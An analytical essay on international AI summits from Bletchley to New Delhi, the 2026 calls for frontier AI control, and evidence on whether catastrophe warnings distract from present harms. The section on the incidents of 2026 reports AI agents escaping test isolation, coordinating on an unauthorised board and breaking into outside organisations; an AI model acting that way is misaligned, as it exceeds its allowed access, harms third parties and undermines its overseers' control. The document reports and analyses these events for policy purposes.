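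Another reader might classify a few items differently. "Safety" in Seoul could count as frontier risk, because the annex and the companies' commitments dealt with advanced models. The future of work in Paris could count as a present harm if the concern was how employers treat workers. Economic growth in New Delhi could count as development. Even with all three changes, frontier risk would fall from the whole agenda at Bletchley to a third of it in Seoul and none of it afterwards.

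Critics of Bletchley had wanted more attention to present harms, but by this count none of the three later hosts made them a priority. France came closest with its work on jobs. As the summits focused less on frontier risk, governments turned mainly to development, investment and science. If frontier risk had been the only thing keeping present harms off the agenda, they should have gained much more attention after that shift.

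Development, by contrast, gained attention as frontier risk declined. The decline may have made room for it, but the summits also grew. Bletchley lasted two days and had around 100 participants. The New Delhi event lasted six days, and about 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer. Much of the added discussion of development could therefore have fit into the extra time without displacing anything. The hosts also changed, so comparing the summits cannot separate the effect of the reduced focus on frontier risk from the effect of India hosting.

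The count also gives equal weight to a promise to train millions of workers and a promise to write a playbook. It excludes passages outside the lists, such as the strong language about present harms at Bletchley. It also excludes side agreements, which in Seoul were almost entirely about frontier risk and in Paris included the platform for AI in the public interest. Its biggest limitation is that the texts do not show how long ministers discussed each subject.

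### The incidents of 2026

Frontier risk might have continued to fade from international meetings if AI agents had not begun to break into real computer systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

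These events changed the argument about frontier risk. At Bletchley, loss of control had been a worry about future models. The incidents of 2026 showed that agents could get past the limits their developers had set and harm outsiders, though they did not prove that AI could threaten humanity. They were also hard to assign to one side of the debate, because frontier risk had become a present harm for the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

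### The Norway–Finland call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories referred to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They made three demands:

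1. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

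Støre compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments might agree, for example, that a model crosses a threshold if it can break into protected networks without human help. If testers found that a new model could do this, the institution would call the member states together and check whether the developer's safeguards met the common standard. However, the signatories did not define any thresholds or create a body, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), so they would have to negotiate all of this first.

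In the second demand, the signatories asked governments to give countries in all regions the capacity to evaluate models, and said they wanted to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. At Bletchley, governments had only welcomed policies that "could help" developing countries. The difference matters for the crowding-out dispute because the call made help with capacity part of the plan for frontier risk itself. That help was limited to the skills needed to test models, though, and the call did not cover most other development priorities, such as computing power for local businesses.

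Twenty countries and the European Commission supported the appeal at first, including Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Germany. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission supported it, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues.

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights organisation, feared that the initiative would waste time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that society was losing control over companies, not over a technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the American government could act immediately by enforcing existing laws and making developers liable. On this argument, slow diplomacy could crowd out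 quick enforcement within the response to frontier risk. Diplomats and enforcement officials are mostly different people, so negotiating need not reduce enforcement, though politicians could use the negotiations as an excuse to wait.

### AI at the General Assembly

The annual debate of the UN General Assembly began the next day. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, later said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues. In his closing speech, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 of 194 delegations, compared with five delegations four years earlier, Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported. News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) found 122 countries. By all three counts, around two thirds of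 the speakers mentioned AI.

Rahman also said that more delegations had addressed AI than climate change or human rights. But his spokesperson said the next day that nearly three quarters of the participants had mentioned climate, which would put it ahead of AI. Even if Rahman was right, his count would not show that AI was displacing other subjects, since a leader can mention both AI and climate in one speech, and a sentence about AI takes little time from anything else.

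The speakers were not all talking about frontier risk either. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) describes large differences among them. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Macron wanted every region to have its own computing capacity and models, and to be able to audit the systems it used. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, criticised the power of a few technology companies, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI would deepen inequality if countries did not prepare for it. Interest in controlling AI and in distributing its benefits fairly therefore rose together at this meeting.

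### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron held a meeting in Paris with about fifty participants, some of whom joined by video. The participants included heads of state and government, the American treasury secretary, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration, published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), that was much more specific about frontier risk than the statement from the Paris summit 21 months earlier.

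The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains three main commitments. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focusing on loss of control and on misuse in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They accepted the principle that everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role. They also promised to share information about serious incidents and to develop early warning systems.

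The developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and maintain a means of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise goes beyond release decisions and addresses the kind of incident that occurred in the summer, when agents caused harm during tests. Policymakers promised employees and other whistleblowers secure channels for reporting risks.

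With an international reporting system, a company in Canada that found its agent had copied passwords from a bank in the Netherlands during a test might inform its government, which would pass the warning to the Dutch authorities in an agreed format. Other developers could then check whether their own agents had used the same weakness. The signatories have not yet created such a system. They agreed only to strengthen existing reporting arrangements and to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

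Nine governments, including Britain, Japan, Canada and Sierra Leone, signed on the first day, along with nine companies. Hugging Face, which was attacked in July, signed, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had carried out the summer's break-ins. By 20 November, Gill counted 17 states and ten developers as signatories. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary attended. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google and Meta had both made the Seoul commitments, so in this respect the group of companies was weaker than at Seoul.

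Critics have again questioned the value of promises without enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa said he agreed with everything in the text, but that voluntary standards had not worked before and would not work without regulators. The signatories evidently did not think the Seoul commitments were enough, since they treated them as groundwork and asked for more disclosure, evaluation and oversight.

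The Paris Call contains almost nothing on discrimination, surveillance or computing power for poorer countries, though its supporters said that testing methods and results should be more accessible to countries across different regions. Its text is about as narrow as the Bletchley agenda. But Macron called a separate meeting for it, so it did not take summit time away from development.

### Did the incidents cause the return?

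The incidents are the best explanation for the timing. The Norway–Finland signatories cited them, and the Paris commitments on shutdown and incident reports respond to problems of this kind. The same French president hosted a summit with little on frontier risk in February 2025 and then organised a meeting devoted to it in November 2026. France still had investment interests in 2026, so those interests alone cannot explain the change.

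Such interests were compatible with concern about frontier risk. Shortly before Canada signed the Paris Call, its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in the AI company Cohere, which also signed. Macron told the General Assembly that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models. Countries may want stricter testing partly because they hope it will lead people and businesses to trust and use AI more, an aim that the signatories in Paris stated openly.

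American policy does not explain the return of frontier risk either. Trump was as opposed to international control of AI as before, so if Washington's preferences had determined the agenda, frontier risk should have remained marginal. Those preferences did affect who signed, since the United States stayed out of both autumn calls and a group of mostly smaller and medium-sized powers took the lead.

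The incidents were only part of the cause. According to ABC Color, the November meeting continued contacts between political leaders and AI companies that had begun at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Støre also attributed his initiative to concerns among people at AI companies about how capable their systems were becoming. The break-ins probably sped up a change that had already begun and brought in governments that had paid it less attention.

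### What is in store for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. It supported the texts from Bletchley and New Delhi and the ministers' statement in Seoul, so its record does not commit it to either agenda. It was not among the first signatories of the Norway–Finland call or the Paris Call.

Supporters of the two calls could bring unfinished work to Geneva, including common standards for testing models, a system for reporting incidents and a possible international institution. Norway is likely to keep pressing the subject. It will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have reason to expect further work on skills and access.

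The Swiss organisers could cover incident reporting as well as skills and access by lengthening the programme, as India did, or by treating the capacity to test models as part of both subjects. Cutting sessions on skills and access to make room for incident reporting would be a much clearer case of crowding out than anything in the summit texts so far.

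## Does talk of catastrophic risk draw attention away from present harms?

The organisers of a summit can make room for more subjects by adding days, as India did. Public and political attention may be harder to extend, and many critics think that warnings about AI catastrophe use up too much of it. Their reasoning, known as the distraction argument, has four steps:

1. People, newsrooms and officials can attend to only a few AI problems at a time.
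2. Warnings of catastrophe capture much of that attention.
3. Governments act on the problems that get attention.
4. Governments therefore do less about present harms than they would have done without the warnings.

Warnings about catastrophic risk can draw attention away from present harms, but they can also get a great deal of attention without doing so. Suppose a newspaper's only AI reporter is investigating an algorithm that wrongly cuts off disability benefits when a researcher at an AI company resigns and warns that AI could kill everyone. If the editor moves the reporter to the new story, the article on benefits may never appear, and a parliamentary committee that would have held a hearing about it may never learn of the problem. But the editor might hire a second reporter instead, the committee might hear about the algorithm from a charity, or the warnings might take space from sport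 rather than from other AI stories.

### The critics' case in their own words

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded within days in a statement for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They criticised the letter for addressing none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they build their models and answer for what the models produce.

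Alex Hanna, also of DAIR, and Bender applied the argument to policy in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. In their view, AI companies publish poor research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their example was the summer of 2023, when company executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary promises about the most significant AI risks. Hanna and Bender thought this wording hinted at a theoretical apocalypse instead of harms people were already suffering.

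Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute made a similar point to the governments and executives at Bletchley. In her *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she said that "we cannot give the present a clean chit" (a clean bill of health) while looking to the frontier. She asked what would happen to systems already on the market that had known effects on jobs, privacy and information.

Officials have limited time and often depend on companies for technical knowledge. If companies mostly supply them with research about future dangers, they may put off dealing with well-documented harms, even if the public stays just as worried about those harms. This argument from the critics is stronger than the claim that frightened readers forget about discrimination. However, Gebru, Bender, Hanna and Kak mostly offer evidence that the harms are real, and do not compare what regulators did about them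 before and after the warnings began.

The argument has since taken other forms. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that those who promote AI and those who warn of extinction support the same picture of an all-powerful technology. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, from October 2026, applies the argument to war. It argues that speculation about AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about AI that remains under human control, such as Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used to select targets in Gaza.

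Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that Gebru told CNN in late 2026 that talk of future autonomous machines and of geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination. If she is right, talk of rivalry between states would still divert some attention from present harms even if nobody warned about extinction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, formally set out the argument that warnings of existential risk distract from present harms, and found it largely unsupported. For each supposed effect of the warnings, they asked whether it had occurred, whether the warnings had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment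 and the warnings. They accept that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, removing biased or toxic material from training data would reduce a present harm but might do little to prevent extinction.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru and Bender had attacked, so his side of the dispute is clear. He and his colleagues argue mainly from examples and take their data on attention from an analysis by Grunewald (2023).

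### Does reading about catastrophe make people care less about other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. Participants were recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and the samples were balanced by gender and political views.

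The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, the most extreme form of frontier risk. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across subjects.

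The participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". The researchers realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In June they used all three measures.

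The table gives the estimated effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
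| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
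| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually take values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would probably have passed that test by luck even if all were false, and the adjusted values correct for this.

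People who read about catastrophe thought AI was more capable of causing one. They did not become consistently less worried about present harms, and in February they also thought AI was more capable of causing those. In June, participants still rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential risks, and more likely to cause them. They rated the potential impact of both as about equal.

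One result fits the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, about 5% of the scale's range. After correction, this difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in the larger June sample it disappeared. The June sample had no British participants, though, so the experiments can't rule out a small effect in Britain. The article's title is therefore slightly too strong. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

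The experiments also have limits that more participants would not remove. People rated each problem separately, so they could give every one nine out of ten without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. They measured opinions right after participants read a few headlines, and many of them had probably seen such warnings already by 2024. Most importantly, they asked everyone about present harms, whereas in ordinary life someone who sees only stories about catastrophe may never hear of the faulty benefits algorithm. The experiments also did not test whether talk of catastrophe leads editors to drop stories or ministers to postpone problems.

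Longer exposure may have larger effects. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, and the survey covered catastrophe but not present harms. The results therefore show that a long discussion can change newcomers' minds about frontier risk, but not whether it makes them care less about anything else.

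### Public interest after the warnings of 2023

Grunewald used public data to test the distraction argument. Existential risk from AI began to receive much more attention in the spring of 2023, after the open letter, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, and a statement on extinction signed by many researchers and company heads. Grunewald reasoned that if the argument were right, interest in present harms should have fallen. He examined policy, internet searches, Twitter followers and grants, and compared AI with environmentalism.

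The searches provide the most detailed evidence. Grunewald used Google data from January 2022 onwards for 14 topics, including present harms and the people and organisations that campaign against them. He estimated how interest in existential risk affected each topic, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much interest in a topic normally varies. Five of them are:

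| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after the burst of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League (a campaign group) | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

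For ten of the 14 topics, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. It was positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and negative for copyright and AI ethics. Searches for copyright grew strongly after the spring of 2023, but according to the estimate they would have grown even more without the interest in existential risk, so rising interest in a topic does not disprove crowding out. Copyright is a poor measure of concern about AI, though, because many people search for it for other reasons.

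Most of the other evidence also suggests that talk of catastrophic risk has not distracted from present harms. Critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence for distraction, but gave it less weight because international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers.

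Grunewald concluded that the evidence gave "some reason to think" that attention to existential risk had not reduced attention or resources for present harms. The data can't support a much stronger conclusion, because the release of ChatGPT makes it hard to tell how far interest in present harms would have risen without the warnings about existential risk. His model accounts for the release only if no other unmeasured event influenced both kinds of search, and he admits that such events probably did. His data also end in 2023, and foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some effects may have come later.

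Grunewald disclosed that he works in AI governance and is closer to people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. He suspected that the dispute over distraction stems from a more basic disagreement about the size of the risks. If extinction is practically impossible, any hour a minister spends on it is wasted, even if she would otherwise have spent it on something unrelated to AI. If there is a real chance of extinction, the hour may be well spent even if other work suffers somewhat.

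### Do warnings of catastrophe take over the news?

Several studies cited in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that news coverage of AI has increased sharply in recent years, so newspapers can print more about catastrophe without printing less about discrimination. But there is still limited room on a front page or at the top of a television bulletin.

Studies of news content do not show that catastrophe usually dominates coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared press articles with academic papers on AI risk and found that the press gave more weight to tangible effects on society. Misinformation ranked seventh among the risks in academic papers but played a larger role in the news. Deliberate misuse ranked second in the news and third in the papers, but it is hard to classify as either a present harm or a catastrophic risk because it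 can mean a telephone scam or a biological weapon.

There is also some contrary evidence. Hoes and Gilardi, citing a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins, note that alarmist reporting on AI often follows existential-risk themes. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, examined 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found a cautionary bias in the North American ones. But cautionary articles may be about job losses rather than extinction, so this finding does not show which worry received more coverage.

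Warnings of catastrophe may not take news coverage away from present harms, because without them editors might have run stories about new chatbots instead. Felix Simon, who studies journalism and AI, told Straight Arrow News for *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that coverage concentrates on big model releases and underestimates the effects AI already has. Marisa Porto of the University of North Carolina said that reporters rarely return to ask whether a product worked or what harm it did.

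The best example of catastrophic risk capturing public attention is from September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Bonilla (2026) reports in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that the following week the American networks ABC and NBC led their evening news with fears of an AI apocalypse. Bonilla was writing for NewsBusters, a conservative site that attacks the mainstream press, so his article is better evidence of what led the news than of how fair the coverage was.

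Bender complained about who was speaking in these reports, criticising "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* builds on her criticism, arguing that journalists believed people from the industry too readily and ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* found that only two opinions were getting attention: that AI might well kill everyone, and that such warnings were just marketing. Both are about extinction, so even people who rejected the warnings helped keep them in the news.

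Warnings of catastrophe can clearly dominate the news for a while, but none of these accounts identifies which stories got less coverage as a result. The coverage was also partly a response to AI agents breaking into real systems over the summer, which reporters would have had good reason to cover even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

### From attention to policy

Big Technology reported that American politicians responded to the wave of attention by seizing on the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres. The governments that signed the Norway–Finland call later that month referred to the break-ins, so they were reacting at least partly to events. Both responses suggest that governments are more likely to act on problems in the news, as the distraction argument assumes.

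It is much less clear that governments did less about present harms as a result. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, objecting, as Swoboda and colleagues note, that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. Newsom may have been unusual, but he had heard the warnings and still acted on present harms first. The summits provide similar evidence, because present harms did not become a priority when later hosts turned away from frontier risk.

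*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears about existential risk exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Its members may have already seen such distraction, or they may have been guarding against it.

The two concerns can also support each other politically. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to expect campaigners on existential risk to weaken those working on present harms. He found that each group had often benefited from the other's work, even though they rarely cooperated. In September 2026, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* took catastrophic risk seriously and concluded that governments should regulate aggressively. The magazine published its attack on talk of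 extinction only weeks later. The two writers disagreed about which danger matters most, but neither wanted to leave the companies unchecked.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, describes the question as contested. According to the review, the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they do not settle whether institutions shift their agendas, funding, expertise or regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The present evidence cannot confirm or rule out such a gap among officials.

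### How to measure an effect on officials

Distraction is most plausible among officials, because their working time is closer to a fixed quantity than readers' concern is. Suppose a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings and plans four on present harms from AI and six on telecommunications. After a wave of warnings, it decides to hold three on frontier risk. The ratio that measures crowding out, c, is 1 if the committee cancels three hearings on present harms to make room, and 0 if it cancels three on telecommunications, because present harms then keep all four hearings.

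The cancelled hearings are the important part, and researchers could look for them by comparing any work plans that committees or ministries published before September 2026 with what happened afterwards. Ministers' diaries and interviews with their staff could then show whether the warnings or something else, such as an election, caused the changes.

Researchers could also adapt the Zurich experiment for civil servants and legislative staff. They could brief a randomly chosen half of them on frontier risk, then ask everyone to divide twenty hours of committee time among several subjects, some unrelated to AI. Because the hours are fixed, participants couldn't give every problem a high priority. Their answers would still be hypothetical, so a real memo postponing a hearing on biased hiring software to make room for one on extinction would be stronger evidence. Critics who work with regulators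 are well placed to look for such a memo.

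## Who is invited and who sets the agenda

A host can push a subject aside through its choice of guests, without anyone arguing against it. Suppose a government holds a summit on the software that welfare offices use to detect fraud. It will probably invite caseworkers, social-security lawyers and people whose benefits a program stopped by mistake. Their background papers will cover error rates and appeals, and ministers may agree that every claimant can ask a human to review the decision. If the same government holds a summit on frontier models, it will invite the companies that build them and the researchers who test them. Their papers will cover dangerous capabilities, and ministers will agree on tests without anyone having proposed a right to human review.

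Critics of Bletchley believed that the host's choice of topic had determined who counted as an expert, that the experts had shaped the background papers, and that the papers had limited what governments could agree on. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* cites the summit's vocabulary as a sign of industry influence, since "frontier AI" echoes the name of the large developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told the magazine that she would rather start from people's rights than from a technology's risks. She became suspicious when so many companies readily accepted the risk-based approach. A summit on rights would have needed different experts, because lawyers and regulators know more about rights than AI developers do.

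A summit's focus on frontier risk need not determine who is invited or what is discussed. The British government invited people who disliked that focus, and its discussion paper covered more subjects than the declaration's agenda.

### The open letter before the summit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC coordinated it with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, two British groups that campaign on data and digital rights. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists among the signatories Amnesty International, Privacy International, Consumers International, and American, European and international trade union confederations.

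The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and objected that the companies building frontier systems were now trying to shape the rules. They wanted the communities most exposed to AI's harms to have an "equal seat at the table". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, complained that unions and wider civil society had no proper representation.

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, updated the next day, supports her complaint about unions. It includes 120 governments and organisations besides the host, and none of them is a trade union. However, two of the signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, are on the list.

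The letter objected to both the topic and the guest list, but a host could have addressed one objection without the other. It could have invited unions to discuss loss of control, or held a summit on hiring software and invited only the firms that sell it.

### The statement from people who attended

The second protest came from inside the summit, on its first day. Scientific American attributes it to 11 organisations, but the published text, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), lists seven organisations and five individuals as signatories. The organisations included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, also signed, so not all the protesters doubted that such risks deserved attention.

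These signatories mainly wanted regulation. They asked governments to enforce existing laws and then add new ones, with independent testing at every stage of an AI system's life, legal liability for harm, and penalties that regulators could impose. They thought these institutions would also prepare society for later risks. Like Sunak, they did not want companies to be left to judge their own safety, but they concluded that voluntary measures would not be enough.

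The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) describes its signatories as based in Britain and the United States. They admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected by AI, and they asked for more voices from outside the richer countries. Inviting more people from the same circle would not have given a Kenyan data labeller, for example, much more of a say.

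The signatories had seats at the summit, and one of them, Marietje Schaake, chaired a roundtable, but they had little influence on the declaration. Governments released it the same day the roundtables met, so they must have settled most of the wording beforehand. If so, taking part in the preparations mattered more than attending, and an extra seat for a union at Bletchley would have come too late to change the text.

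### Amba Kak on corporate power

In her speech on the summit's second day, Kak, of the AI Now Institute, also warned government leaders and company executives that they risked strengthening a handful of companies' hold over the economy and social institutions. She said these companies had accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital through a business built on surveillance, while regulators acted too late. She said the push for ever larger models made the problem worse because few firms controlled the resources needed to build them. Nvidia had a near monopoly on chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing, she said.

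Kak thought this concentration was bad for innovation and national security, deepened global inequality and could leave the financial system dependent on single points of failure. She was most worried about its effect on democracy. She described herself as one of "woefully few" civil-society voices in the room and hoped the meetings in South Korea and France would be broader and challenge corporate power.

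Kak's objection also applies to summits on other subjects. A summit on AI for farming could strengthen the same cloud companies if ministers left it with plans to buy their services. The Bletchley summit had evidently not stopped work on competition elsewhere. Kak herself pointed to progress such as a report by Britain's competition authority and an American executive order that encouraged regulators to consider competition in AI.

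### Why Britain wanted a small meeting with China and the companies

Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said that Bletchley Park was a small venue and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), they planned to split the places roughly among ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society.

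Six days before the summit, Sunak said in a speech that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, which meant inviting China. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* supports his decision, arguing that excluding China would not have slowed its development of AI. But Britain kept some discussions for closer partners. Scoop's *Rishi Sunak’s AI Pitch* reports that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions in which "like-minded countries" worked together.

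A summit on frontier risk had reason to invite companies, because they had built the models and only they could give governments early access to them. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the summit, accepts much of the criticism, including that the agenda worsened the summit's problems with inclusion and that American technology companies had helped to shift the debate towards catastrophe. Yet it calls the companies' involvement "a boon", because rules are unlikely to work without their support.

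Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, added that nobody had yet done in-depth international work solely on frontier AI. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Marsh replies that well-funded organisations with links to the industry were already working on catastrophic risk, and that governments should counterbalance such interests. He notes that technology companies spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in a year, while a leading fund for civil-society work on AI spent about €2 million on advocacy. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares a whole industry's lobbying on all subjects with the spending of one fund. Still, a company with a lobbying budget can reach ministers without a summit, while a small charity may have few other chances to do so.

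### Who took part in each meeting

The figures for Bletchley and Seoul come from the British government's lists of participants, which name each organisation. Later organisers mostly counted people, so the rows of the table are only partly comparable. A dash means the organisers gave no separate number.

| Meeting | Governments | Companies and industry bodies | Academic and civil-society bodies | People |
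|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28, including the host | 40 | 46 | About 100 planned, about 150 reported |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 20, including the hosts | 18 | 9 | – |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 countries | – | – | More than 1,000 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 100 countries | More than 100 chief executives expected | – | About 600,000 |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members; at least 111 took part | – | – | – |

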